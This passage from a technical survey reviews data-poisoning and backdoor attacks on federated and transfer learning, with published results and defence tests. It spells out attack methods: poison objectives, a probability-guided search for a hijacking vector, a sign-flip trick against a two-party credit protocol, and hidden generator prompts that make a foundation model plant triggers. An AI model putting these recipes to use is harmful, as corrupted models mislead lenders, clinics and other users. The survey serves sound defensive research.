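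*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) attacked extractors trained on unlabelled images. The attacker starts with a clean extractor, unlabelled images and at least one ordinary photo of the target class, called the reference. The attacker then trains the extractor to bring the representations of images with the trigger close to the reference's, while keeping the reference's own representation the same and leaving the representations of ordinary images almost unchanged.

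They also measured the trigger's success rate with a clean extractor, a figure missing for FB-FTL. The trigger was a white square. STL-10 is another collection of photos in ten classes.

| Pretrained on | Adapted to | Success with clean extractor | Success with corrupted extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 37.5% | 99.1% |
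| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.4% | 99.7% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 46.1% | 97.6% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 98.5% |

Poisoning therefore accounts for 52 to 96 percentage points. The clean figures for SVHN are high because the target digit happened to be the most common class. The adapted models' accuracy on ordinary images usually changed by less than one point.

A single corrupted extractor also worked with three triggers for three different tasks, with success rates of at least 93% on each. This experiment most resembles, of the set, a federation whose clients work in different domains, but Jia and colleagues trained each classifier separately and no parties exchanged updates. The attack also worked on an image extractor released by Google and on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images.

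The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of reference photo. With one photo of a truck, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time, but with two others it succeeded only 11.6% and 0.2% of the time, because the victim's classifier did not classify those photos as trucks. An attacker cannot check this in advance without access to the classifier. Using all three photos together succeeded 99.2% of the time, so an attacker can guard against a bad choice with little extra effort.

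### When retraining removes the fault

Yao and colleagues tested whether a victim could remove a latent backdoor by retraining more of the model. They planted the trigger in the 14th of the face model's 16 layers. The backdoor remained when the victim retrained only later layers, but its success rate fell to 0% when the victim also retrained earlier ones. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell as they retrained more layers on the same data.

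The victim also doesn't know which layer contains the trigger. An attacker wants to plant it in the earliest layer possible. Yao and colleagues could not do this reliably with their data and computing power, but they expect that a better-equipped attacker might. In their traffic sign model, the trigger was in the last convolutional layer. A federation that freezes all the convolutional layers and retrains everything above them would keep that trigger intact.

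### Correctly labelled poison

Freezing the feature extractor also helps attackers who cannot change it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) showed that one correctly labelled training image could be enough to make a model misclassify a chosen photo. The attacker does not need to add a trigger to that photo or alter it in any other way.

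Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular fish as a dog. The attacker starts from a photo of a dog, $b$, and changes it slightly so that its representation moves next to that of the fish, $t$. With $f$ as the frozen extractor, the poison is the image $x$ that minimises

$$\|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The first term moves the representation toward the fish, and the second keeps the image looking like the original dog. A larger $\beta$ makes the change harder to see. An honest reviewer will correctly label the result "dog". Training then has to shift the boundary between the classes to put this image on the dog side, and the fish image close to it in representation space usually ends up there too.

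Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of the InceptionV3 network on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish, plus one poisoned image. They repeated this 1,099 times, each with a different target photo, and the attack always succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

They caution that 100% is not generally achievable. The last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. An exact fit is not guaranteed with a larger dataset. With the same extractor and ten classes, the layer would have 20,480 weights, fewer than the 25,000 private images in FB-FTL's CIFAR-10 tests. One image would also have little effect on an average over many clients. The danger is greater when a client with a few hundred records adapts the last layer for its own use, because the layer can then fit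 a single poisoned record exactly.

A single poisoned image no longer worked when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Training corrected the feature extractor so that it again represented a poisoned frog as a frog, while the target airplane stayed among the airplanes. The researchers therefore used 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This attack succeeded about 60% of the time in getting a bird classified as a dog. In getting an airplane classified as a frog, it succeeded for 53% of random targets and 70% of the airplanes about which the model was least confident.

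Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, later designed correctly labelled poisons that work on networks the attacker has not seen. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, centred the poisons' representations on the target's and reported a success rate 26.75% higher than the best earlier attack when the victim retrains the whole network. All three groups studied ordinary transfer learning, so their results do not show how much averaging across clients would weaken the attack.

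### Making alignment match the wrong classes

The attacks described so far would work even if the source and target data looked alike. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) studied an attack that depends on the difference between domains. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the source data has labels and the target data has none, and training aligns the representations of the two. The experiments were not federated, since one person held both domains.

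The tests used the digit datasets SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds) and USPS (digits from postal mail). Mehra and colleagues took images from the target domain, labelled each with the next digit, so that a one was labelled as a two, and added them to the source data. The number of poisoned images was 10% of the number of target images. For comparison, they also added mislabelled images from the source domain.

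The table shows accuracy on the target domain for DANN, which trains the extractor until a second network cannot classify the representations by domain.

| Source → target | Clean data | Mislabelled source images added | Mislabelled target images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 78.1% | 70.3% | 1.5% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 76.2% | 70.0% | 0.5% |
| MNIST → USPS | 92.2% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| USPS → MNIST | 92.7% | 92.1% | 5.8% |

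Guessing at random among ten digits would give an accuracy of about 10%. The poisoned models did worse because they had learned to match each target digit with the wrong source digit.

The origin of the poison matters so much because the target domain has no correct labels to counteract it. Suppose that the source has 60,000 labelled images, the target has 10,000 unlabelled ones, and the attacker adds 1,000 labelled, poisoned images, which make up less than 2% of all labelled images. If the poisoned images come from the source domain, the training data also contains thousands of similar images with correct labels. If they come from the target domain, they are the only labelled images that look like the target.

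The alignment loss does not correct the error because it compares the two domains as a whole. Matching the target's ones with the source's twos can make the domains overlap just as well as the correct match, and the false labels then determine which match results. The source error and the distance between the domains both remain low, but the bound from Ben-David and colleagues still allows a high target error in this case.

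Smaller amounts of poison also reduced accuracy. On MNIST → USPS, poison equal to 2% of the target data lowered DANN's accuracy from 92.2% to 63.5%, and 4% lowered it to 28.4%. Another method, CDAN, which also uses its provisional predictions for target images when aligning the domains, stayed at 90.2% with 4% poison but fell to 1.9% with 10%.

A pretrained extractor weakened the poison's effect. On Office-31, a set of pictures of office objects from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera, the researchers started from a network pretrained on general photographs. With 10% poison, DANN's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 59.8% when it transferred from Amazon to the SLR pictures. It fell much further in the opposite direction, from 64.7% to 17.6%, but the amount of poison was also much larger relative to the source data. Amazon has about five times as many images as the SLR set, so 10% of the target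 equalled roughly half of the source.

Mehra and colleagues also hid the poison by blending a faint target image into a source image of the same digit and giving the result a false label. On MNIST → MNIST-M, an opacity of 10% was enough to lower DANN's accuracy from 76.2% to 7.2%. On MNIST → USPS, it took an opacity of 30% to lower accuracy to 39.3%.

This attack would be harder for a dishonest source party in a federation, because the target's records stay with their owner and the attacker would need similar ones from elsewhere. The bank in the two-party protocol could not add retail records, since its table has different columns. But it supplies the labels for shared customers, which are the only labels attached to the retailer's features. As with the mislabelled target images, there would be no correct labels to counteract false ones. False labels could plausibly cause the same kind of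 mismatch, though Mehra and colleagues tested only images that a single network could process.

### Compromised foundation models in a federation

A server that lacks data for pretraining can generate some with a foundation model. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when an attacker has tampered with that foundation model. In the experiments, the server trains a starting model on 10,000 synthetic records and sends it to every client for further training on clean private data.

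The attacker hides instructions in the generator's prompt, without retraining the generator, so that it adds a trigger to some of the records and labels them incorrectly. For news items, the trigger was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" at the end of the text. For images, it was a tennis ball next to a dog, and the image was labeled "cat". The paper gives the poisoned share as 20%, but the instructions it prints specify 10%.

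The researchers compared this attack with a single malicious client that trained on records with the same trigger. Each round included 15 of the 100 clients in the larger federation and all ten in the smaller one. The table gives attack success rates for evenly divided data.

| Task | Clients | No attack | One malicious client | Corrupted generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 100 | 1.2% | 7.5% | 93.8% |
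| News topics | 10 | 0.7% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| Film reviews | 100 | 22.3% | 65.8% | 99.8% |
| Film reviews | 10 | 42.1% | 100% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 74.4% |

Corrupting the generator is an advantage mostly when there are many clients. In the larger federation, a malicious client took part in about 15% of rounds, and in those rounds it was one of 15 clients in the average. In the smaller one, it made up a tenth of the average in every round, which was enough for the attack to work. The starting model reaches every client, however many there are. The figures for film reviews overstate the attack's effect, because up to 42% of the inputs with the trigger were already misclassified without an attack.

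The backdoor weakened only slightly over 50 rounds of clean training, even though the paper does not mention freezing any layers. This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that latent backdoors disappeared when they retrained earlier layers. The results probably differ because Yao and colleagues' models had more left to learn. Their victims trained the model on new classes, which can change its layers a great deal. The federated clients started from a model that already fitted their task, and their clean records contained no trigger that would expose the error. Leaving layers unfrozen may therefore offer little protection if training barely changes them.

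A server can also unknowingly renew the backdoor. In *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024), the server keeps the poisoned synthetic data and trains on them again after each round to combine the clients' knowledge. With 100 clients and evenly divided CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate was 96.4% with a corrupted generator, 4.0% with one malicious client and 3.9% without an attack. With ten clients, it was 93.8% with the corrupted generator and 40.6% with the malicious client.

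The same attack works when clients use different model architectures. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) applied it to FedMD, with synthetic records as the public data. Every client first trains on these records and learns the false association. When the clients later exchange predictions on the same records, their wrong answers are similar, so the consensus reinforces the backdoor.

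| Task, unevenly divided data | Clients | One malicious client | Corrupted generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50 | 0.01% | 86.0% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 74.1% | 63.9% |
| News topics | 50 | 0.3% | 72.2% |
| News topics | 5 | 41.9% | 19.8% |

With five clients, attacking through a malicious client worked better than corrupting the generator. The comparison may understate what a malicious client can do. In the malicious-client runs, the public data included records with the trigger so that the client's false predictions could spread to the other clients. But those records were correctly labeled, so pretraining on them would also have trained every model to ignore the trigger.

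In all three papers, the clients received portions of a single dataset, as in the tests of FB-FTL. The only domain shift was between the generated records and the real ones. The tests are therefore relevant to a federation that pretrains on synthetic data, but they do not show whether the backdoor would survive at hospitals with different scanners or patients.

### What the attacker must control

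| Attack | What the attacker must control | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious client | Its own records or updates | A place in the federation, in enough rounds to matter |
| Corrupted extractor | The model that the server adopts | Images of the target class, and a good guess at which layers will stay frozen |
| Correctly labelled poison | One or more training records | The extractor or a similar one, and the target image |
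| Poisoned domain adaptation | Part of the labelled source data | Records like those of the target party |
| Corrupted generator | The instructions that the generator receives | A trigger and knowledge of the task |

A malicious client already belongs to the federation and receives the new model after each round in which it takes part, so it can adjust its attack. Its influence shrinks as more clients join. An attacker who publishes a corrupted extractor can reach every client, but only if the server chooses that extractor, and cannot change the attack afterwards. If the clients retrain an earlier layer than expected, the attack may fail without the attacker finding out.

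Poisoned synthetic data should be easier to detect than a malicious client's poisoned records, because the server holds the synthetic data and can read it without breaching anyone's privacy. Someone reading a few dozen generated news items would probably notice the same irrelevant sentence at the end of several. A corrupted extractor contains no such visible clue, since it is a list of numbers and performs normally on ordinary images. Finding the fault requires tests designed for that purpose.

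## Experiments on poisoning through split features, related tasks and shared predictions

Parties that hold different data may have no common extractor for an attacker to corrupt, but false data can still pass between them through other connections. Researchers have tested three: different features of the same individuals, models for related tasks that training keeps similar, and predictions that the parties exchange. Almost all the tests used settings related to federated transfer learning, not federated transfer learning itself. The attacks often worked, but between two parties with little overlap, some of the attacks' assumptions would fail and others would be easier to meet.

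### Corrupting a joint prediction without labels

In vertical federated learning, each party runs its features through its own network and sends the resulting representation to a top model, which joins the representations end to end and predicts a class. During training, the party with the labels sends gradients back to the others. Every party takes part in every prediction, so a party without labels controls part of the top model's input both during training and afterwards. It can replace its representation of any customer with any numbers.

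In *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues tested how much one such party can achieve. Their strongest attack has three steps.

1. During training, the attacker adds a fixed pattern of random noise to its representations of some customers in the target class, so that the top model learns to associate the pattern with that class.
2. After training, the attacker starts from this pattern and adjusts it one number at a time, using the model's predicted probabilities as a guide.
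3. The attacker sends the finished vector in place of the true representation of any customer whose prediction it wants to change.

In the second step, the attacker estimates gradients because it lacks the top model and the other parties' data, which it would need to calculate them. It asks for two predictions, one with a number raised by 0.01 and one with the same number lowered by 0.01. Suppose the gap between the target class and its strongest rival is 0.412 in the first case and 0.408 in the second. The slope is 0.004/0.02 = 0.2, so the attacker lowers that number to narrow the gap.

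One test used financial data on 6,819 companies, some of which had gone bankrupt. The attacker held 10% of the 95 attributes and wanted the model to classify bankrupt companies as sound. It poisoned 1% of the training records in the target class. The abstract reports a success rate close to 90% for a binary classifier, while a later passage reports over 99% on the bankruptcy data.

Much of this success comes from manipulating predictions, not from poisoning. When the attacker held more than 30% of the features in the bankruptcy data, the attack's success rate reached nearly 99% without the first step. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker held 30% of each image, the noise pattern alone succeeded almost 0% of the time with 1% of the target class poisoned and just over 10% of the time with 9% poisoned. But poisoning made the other steps more effective. When each party held half of every image, it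 raised the full attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%.

The 10% figure does not hold for harder tasks. Qiu and colleagues found that the attack performed poorly on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the features. With 30%, the attack made the model classify horses as deer 87% of the time but as cars only 0.01% of the time.

A party's share of the features is also only a rough guide to its influence. In a test on Android apps, one party held statistics about the permissions each app requests and the other held the app's description. Qiu and colleagues tried a simpler attack that copies the representation of a record the model already places confidently in the target class. The attack succeeded every time when the party with the permissions used it, and 22% of the time when the party with the descriptions did. Influence depends on how the remaining features are divided, too. An attacker with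 10% of the features did better against nine parties with 10% each than against one party with 90%.

The two-party protocol removes this competition. The retailer's representation $u$ is the only input to a retail customer's score, $\Phi_A \cdot u$, so a dishonest retailer has no honest features to outweigh. It does not need to poison anything or search for a good vector either, because

$$\Phi_A \cdot (-u) = -(\Phi_A \cdot u)$$

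The retailer can send any vector and see which label comes back. If the label is "default", the retailer reverses the sign of every number in the vector. Unless the score is exactly zero, one of the two vectors will produce a prediction of repayment, and the retailer can send that vector for every applicant. The bank cannot see the substitution because the representation is encrypted.

A retailer that lends its own money would only deceive itself by poisoning the score. The danger arises when someone else relies on the score, such as the bank or an outside lender, or when a retailer's employee sells approvals. Qiu and colleagues suggest a similar motive: payment for changing the results of loan applications.

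### Why these attackers infer labels first

An attacker who wants to add a pattern to customers in the target class has to know who some of them are. In vertical learning, the gradients that the attacker receives can reveal this. Take a simple top model that computes one score $\varphi$ and multiplies the attacker's representation by the weights $w$. For a customer with label $y$, the attacker receives the gradient

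$$-\frac{y}{1+e^{\,y\varphi}}\;w$$

If the score is 0.395, the gradient is about $-0.40\,w$ for a customer who repaid and $+0.60\,w$ for one who defaulted. These gradients point in opposite directions, so the attacker can sort the customers into two groups without knowing any labels. If the attacker also knows that one particular customer repaid, it can tell which group is which.

Real top models are more complicated, and the gradient shrinks as the model's predictions improve. For a customer who repaid and already scores 4, it is only $-0.018\,w$. This may help to explain why Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, found that gradients are informative only early in training. The attacker's own representations can also reveal which customers belong together, but only after its network has learned to extract useful information.

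VILLAIN, an attack from 2023, uses inferred labels to plant a backdoor. According to *VFLIP* (2024), the attacker first infers labels and raises its learning rate, which makes the top model depend more on the attacker's representations. It then lowers the rate and starts adding a trigger. The trigger changes the entries of the representation that vary most between customers, and the attacker varies the trigger during training.

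Two different attacks are called BadVFL. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) reports a clean-label backdoor that also begins with label inference and worked on three datasets. *VFLIP* describes the other attack, which alters the attacker's raw records. The attacker replaces its data on customers in the target class with data from customers in other classes and adds a fixed trigger. These customers keep their target-class labels, so the trigger is now the only thing in the attacker's data that consistently goes with that class.

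Zhao, Lu and colleagues argue that all these attacks assume knowledge of the task that an attacker may not have, and that none is feasible without it. Every attack they reviewed requires the attacker to identify some records in the target class, and some also require the model's predicted probabilities. But a wearable-device company that supplies data to an insurer may not know what the insurer is predicting, how many classes there are or what they mean. In their tests, removing knowledge of the task substantially lowered success rates, and attacks with near-perfect published results became ineffective on realistic vertical data.

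Qiu and colleagues defend their assumptions by arguing that a participant may need to see the probabilities because it uses them to make its own decisions, or because its payment depends on how much its data helped. An attacker might also learn a few labels by investigating customers, for example by asking about their loans during a financial consultation.

The objection from Zhao, Lu and colleagues applies much less to the two-party protocol. The retailer joined to predict who would repay, so it knows the task and both classes, and it receives a predicted label for every customer it asks about. However, the gradient signal would be weaker, because the retailer decrypts only the total change to its own network, which combines the effects of many shared customers, while the attacks on vertical learning use a separate gradient for each record.

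In *Personalized Label Inference Attack in Federated Transfer Learning via Contrastive Meta Learning*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2025) present evidence that labels can leak in federated transfer learning, broadly defined. Clients share an extractor but keep their classification layers private, so the server never sees the layers that produce the labels. The attacker is the server, which follows the protocol but tries to infer labels from what it receives.

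The server runs sample images through the extractor that a client uploads and records the output of every layer. Using a few images with known labels, it trains a second model to predict labels from those outputs. It also compares the uploaded extractor with the shared one it sent out, because the differences reflect the client's own data. Without this comparison, the method reached a success rate of 77.5% on CIFAR-10 with 5% of samples labelled. Adding the comparison raised the best result to 79.1%.

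These results came from very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$), where one or two classes can make up most of a client's images. Always guessing the client's most common class could therefore succeed quite often, and that success rate would be a better baseline than the 10% expected from random guessing. The test is also limited evidence that other clients could carry out the attack, because a server sees each client's upload separately and knows who sent it, while a client normally receives only the average. The experiment shows that private classification layers do not by themselves keep labels private, but it did not use the labels for poisoning.

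### False records in the overlap

The attacks on vertical learning assume that every training record describes an individual known to all the parties. When the parties have few individuals in common, poisoning 1% of the target class may not be possible. If they share 200 customers and the target class is the half who repaid, 1% of that class is one person. An attacker would have to corrupt a much larger share of the common records, but that might still be only a few records.

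A simplified version of the two-party protocol shows what those records could do. Suppose that each retail customer has one feature $x$, which is either 1 or −1. The retailer's network multiplies it by a single weight $v$, and the bank's representation of each of the 200 shared customers is also equal to $x$. Minimising the squared alignment loss alone gives $v = 1$. Now someone at the bank replaces 20 of its representations with $-kx$, which points the wrong way and is $k$ times as long. The weight becomes

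$$v = \frac{180 - 20k}{200} = 0.9 - 0.1k$$

With $k = 1$, the weight is 0.8, so every retail customer's score shrinks but keeps its sign. With $k = 10$, the weight is −0.1, which reverses every prediction, including those for people the bank has never seen. Limiting the length of the representations would prevent this, but the retailer receives them encrypted and would have to check the limit without decrypting them.

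An attacker can also do damage without long vectors. Suppose that 30 of the 200 shared customers are students and that the retailer's network has a separate weight for them. If the attacker reverses the bank's representations of 20 students, with $k = 1$, that weight becomes (10 − 20)/30 = −0.33. The retailer would then get the wrong prediction for every student and the right one for everybody else. As with the flipped labels in the translator example, which records the attacker changes matters more than how many.

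These calculations leave out the label loss, which would pull the weights back toward correct scores if the labels were true. They also use networks far simpler than real ones. None of the experiments described here tested the corruption of overlapping records in federated transfer learning. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by falsifying a fixed share of the overlapping records in the protocol of Liu and colleagues, varying the size of the overlap, and measuring accuracy on individuals outside it.

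### Damage that travels between related tasks

Parties can also be connected through their tasks. In federated multi-task learning, each party trains a model for its own task, and training keeps the models of related tasks similar. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, asked whether false records at one party could harm another through this link. They studied a system that minimises

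$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} L\!\left(w_\ell \cdot x_\ell^i,\; y_\ell^i\right) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(W\Omega W^{\top}\right) + \lambda_2\,\|W\|_F^2$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the model of party $\ell$, the matrix $W$ holds all the models as columns, and $L$ is the prediction loss on each record. The matrix $\Omega$ describes how the tasks relate and is learned along with the models. For two parties, if $\Omega$ has 1 on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere, the middle term is $\lambda_1$ times the squared distance between their models. The last term penalizes large weights.

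With one parameter per party, it is easy to see how damage travels. Suppose that party T's data alone would give it the value $a_T$, that party S's data would give $a_S$, and that each party minimises its squared distance from its own value. A penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared difference between the two parameters then gives party T

$$w_T = \frac{(1+\lambda)\,a_T + \lambda\,a_S}{1+2\lambda}$$

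If poison at party S moves $a_S$ by 1, party T's parameter moves by $\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$. This shift is zero without a link ($\lambda = 0$), 0.08 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.33 when $\lambda = 1$. A stronger link lets a party learn more from its partner but also exposes it to more of the partner's errors.

The attack by Sun and colleagues, AT²FL, treats the choice of poison as two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is ordinary training on the clean and false records together. The outer problem is to choose false records that make the resulting models as bad as possible for the targets:

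$$\max_{\hat D_s}\ \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{targets}} L_t\big(D_t,\, w_t\big)$$

where $\hat D_s$ are the false records at the parties the attacker controls, $D_t$ is the clean data of target $t$, and $w_t$ is the model that training gives it. The attacker starts with random false records. After each round of training, it estimates how a small change to each false record would affect the targets' loss and moves the record's features in the harmful direction. It keeps the labels fixed and limits the size of the features. The estimated effect of a record at party $s$ on target $t$ is proportional to the entry of $\Omega$ that links them, so the attacker has no influence on a target with which training has found no relation.

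In a direct attack, the attacker adds false records to the targets' own data, while in an indirect attack it adds them only to other parties' data. Sun and colleagues chose half of the parties as targets and gave each attacked party false records equal to 20% of its clean data. The table gives averages over ten runs. The first three rows show the percentage of wrong classifications, and the last two show the typical error in predicting a symptom score for Parkinson's disease.

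| Data | No attack | Direct, random records | Direct, AT²FL | Indirect, AT²FL | Relative rise from indirect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy images, 6 clinics | 6.9 | 7.7 | 28.6 | 7.3 | 6% |
| Phone motion data, 30 people | 2.6 | 3.3 | 29.4 | 3.4 | 33% |
| Landmine detection, 29 regions | 5.7 | 6.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 31% |
| Parkinson's, total score | 6.3 | 13.7 | 44.9 | 7.8 | 23% |
| Parkinson's, motor score | 4.1 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 6.9 | 66% |

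Direct attacks did severe damage, and chosen records did far more harm than random ones. Indirect attacks did much less, even though the attacker controlled half of the parties. For the endoscopy images, the harm they caused was smaller than the variation between runs.

Sun and colleagues say that the indirect attack worked best on the landmine data because the tasks there were highly correlated. The landmine data did have the largest increase in percentage points among the three classification tests. But the largest relative increase was in the Parkinson's motor scores, and they say the correlations in the Parkinson's data were not close. The formula gives good reason to expect more closely related tasks to transmit more damage, but these five results do not establish how strong the relationship is. A better test would vary the correlation while keeping the data the same.

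All the parties in these experiments recorded the same features, so this was horizontal learning. Sun and colleagues left federated transfer learning for future work. The bank and the retailer could not penalize the distance between their models, because the models take different inputs. Their alignment loss would play a similar role. Its weight $\gamma$ and the number of shared customers would determine how strongly one party's data affect the other. Lowering $\gamma$ would protect the retailer from false records at the bank but would also reduce what it could learn from the true ones.

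A more recent master's thesis, *Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems* (Wang, 2025), tested tasks that differ much more, using six clients that exchange models without a central server. In one experiment, three clients predicted attributes such as smiling or blond hair from photos of faces, while the other three located the eyes, nose and mouth. In another, three clients classified animals and three vehicles. The clients shared their extractors but kept their own final layers, and the system combined the two groups' extractors with a rule designed to reduce conflicts between tasks.

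Wang poisoned one client and tried seven attacks, including label flipping, a visible trigger, enlarged updates and a simplified form of AT²FL. Some attacks spread to other clients through the shared extractor, while others harmed only the poisoned client. Separate tasks and private final layers therefore do not reliably stop an attack from spreading. In each experiment, though, both groups used images from the same dataset, so the results cover different tasks but not different domains.

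### Falsifying shared predictions

The parties in FedMD learn from the average of their raw class scores, called logits, which have no upper or lower limit. In the earlier bear example, the third party's score of −0.4 left the average at 1.0. If that party sent −40 instead, the average would be −12.2, and all three models would learn to give the image a very low bear score.

*Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) presents an attack on these scores that tries to remove information about which classes resemble each other. A model can still learn from this information if the attacker only reverses the scores' signs. For example, if the scores for four classes are 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.8, the reversed scores still indicate that the first two classes are similar and that the last two are as well.

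1. The attacker trains a model on the public data and calculates the average list of scores for each true class.
2. For each list, it sorts the classes into the most likely, the likely and the least likely.
3. It swaps scores between these groups at random and keeps the swaps that mix the groups more thoroughly. It also makes sure that the highest score ends up on the class that had the lowest.
4. During federated training, it rearranges its real predictions in the same way, multiplies them by a number greater than 1 and sends them to the server.

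Yu and colleagues tested the attack on three distillation designs with MNIST handwritten digits. When 30% of the clients were malicious, accuracy fell in all three designs, and the attack did more harm than flipping labels or adding a large vector to honest predictions. The paper shows accuracy only as curves, so the size of the fall is hard to state precisely.

DS-FL sharpens the averaged predictions before the clients learn from them, which reduced the damage when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious. Of the designs tested, FedDF resisted every attack best. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its converting scores into probabilities and doing the distillation on the server. But clients in FedDF upload model parameters, and the server calculates the predictions from those. Yu and colleagues do not explain how a malicious client would rearrange predictions that it does not send, so the result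 for FedDF is difficult to interpret.

Converting scores into probabilities before averaging limits the attacker much more. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) compares this design with federated averaging, in which clients send parameters and one malicious client can move the plain average by any amount. If clients send probabilities instead, the attacker's numbers must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The attacker also affects the server's model only indirectly, by changing the targets on which the server trains it.

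Roux and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the share of malicious clients, and let $\bar Y_H$ and $\bar Y_B$ be the average predictions of the honest and malicious clients for some input. The false predictions change the server's training gradient for that input by at most

$$C\,\alpha\,\big\|\bar Y_H - \bar Y_B\big\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,C\,\alpha$$

where $C$ depends on the model and the input but not on the predictions. The $\sqrt{2}$ is the greatest possible distance between two lists of probabilities, which occurs when each is certain of a different class. With 10% of clients malicious, the change is at most $0.14\,C$, and with 45% it is at most $0.64\,C$. Federated averaging has no such limit.

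An experiment with 20 clients on CINIC-10 compared how well federated averaging and the distillation design withstand poisoning. Federated averaging collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise instead of parameters. The distillation design lost only a little accuracy when 45% of clients sent false predictions. For each public image, these clients all assigned 100% probability to the same randomly chosen class.

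That second attack is fairly weak, because the false class changes from image to image and the errors partly cancel out. A simple calculation shows when a chosen false class would win. Let $p$ be the average probability that honest clients give to the correct class and $q$ the probability they give to the attacker's class. If the malicious clients are certain of their class, it gets the higher average when

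$$\alpha > \frac{p-q}{1+p-q}$$

The attacker needs about 46% of the clients when $p$ is 0.90 and $q$ is 0.05, but just over 9% when $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.4. An attacker with few clients can therefore change the predictions for images on which honest clients' predictions are uncertain, without changing the others.

Roux and colleagues also designed two attacks on distillation. They report that these disrupted training more than earlier attacks did, even in versions of distillation built to resist malicious clients. Another method disguises false predictions to make them harder to detect.

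In their experiments, all the clients had similar data, drawn from the same distribution as the public inputs. Clients in federated transfer learning have data from different domains, so some of their models will be less confident on public inputs unlike their training data. The average predictions would then be less confident too, and an attacker would need to control a smaller share of the clients. If there are only two parties and one is malicious, $\alpha$ is one half, and the attacker can overturn every prediction that the honest party's model makes with less than complete certainty.

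## How well defences have worked in tests

Most defences against poisoning in federated learning examine the updates that clients send to the server. On most datasets, five of these defences made little difference to FB-FTL, the backdoor attack on the frozen-extractor setting. Two of the five sometimes helped the attacker. Changing how the server pretrains the extractor worked better, but only on one dataset. Other defences have done much better in related settings, though usually with clients whose data came from a single dataset.

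### Filtering updates

Arazzi and colleagues found no defence designed for the frozen-extractor setting, so they borrowed five from horizontal learning.

| Defence | What it does with the clients' updates |
|---|---|
| Krum | Adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, averages only the values closest to the median |
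| FoolsGold | Compares the directions of clients' updates over many rounds and gives less weight to clients that resemble one another |
| Flame | Groups updates by direction, keeps the group that holds at least half of the clients, shortens long updates and adds random noise |
| CrowdGuard | Measures how each model's hidden layers behave and removes models that statistical tests mark as unusual |

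Trimmed mean had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers gave it the number of malicious clients. CrowdGuard had less to examine than usual, because the clients' extractors are identical in this setting and only their classification layers can differ.

Arazzi and colleagues tested the FB-FTL attack with triggers of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and SVHN, the attack mostly succeeded about as often with a defence as without one. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, four of the five defences reduced the attack's success rate, but the rate stayed above 50% when the trigger was large. Arazzi and colleagues suggest that honest updates vary less on GTSRB because its 43 classes look alike, which makes false updates stand out more.

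Another possible reason is that the trigger may also cause a clean model to misclassify images, as noted earlier. No filter on updates can prevent that, so even a perfect filter could appear to fail. GTSRB was the only dataset where the share of malicious clients clearly affected the attack, so removing them should help most there. Without the attack's success rate on a clean model, it is unclear whether the filters missed the poison or removed poison that contributed little to the attack.

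### How FoolsGold helped the attacker

The FB-FTL attack succeeded more often with FoolsGold than with no defence on all four datasets, and the increase was especially large on SVHN. Arazzi and colleagues saw a similar effect with CrowdGuard, which they think helped FB-FTL by removing updates that performed poorly. The main published results come from runs with FoolsGold, so the attack's success rates might have been lower with plain averaging.

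FoolsGold was designed to catch an attacker who controls many clients and sends similar updates from all of them. When only one of ten clients is malicious, there is no such group to detect. Arazzi and colleagues found that FoolsGold greatly reduced the weights of honest clients, because their updates resembled one another, but left the malicious client's weight at the maximum of 1. If the weights of nine honest clients fell to 0.3, for example, the attacker's share of the average would rise from 10% to 1/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 27%.

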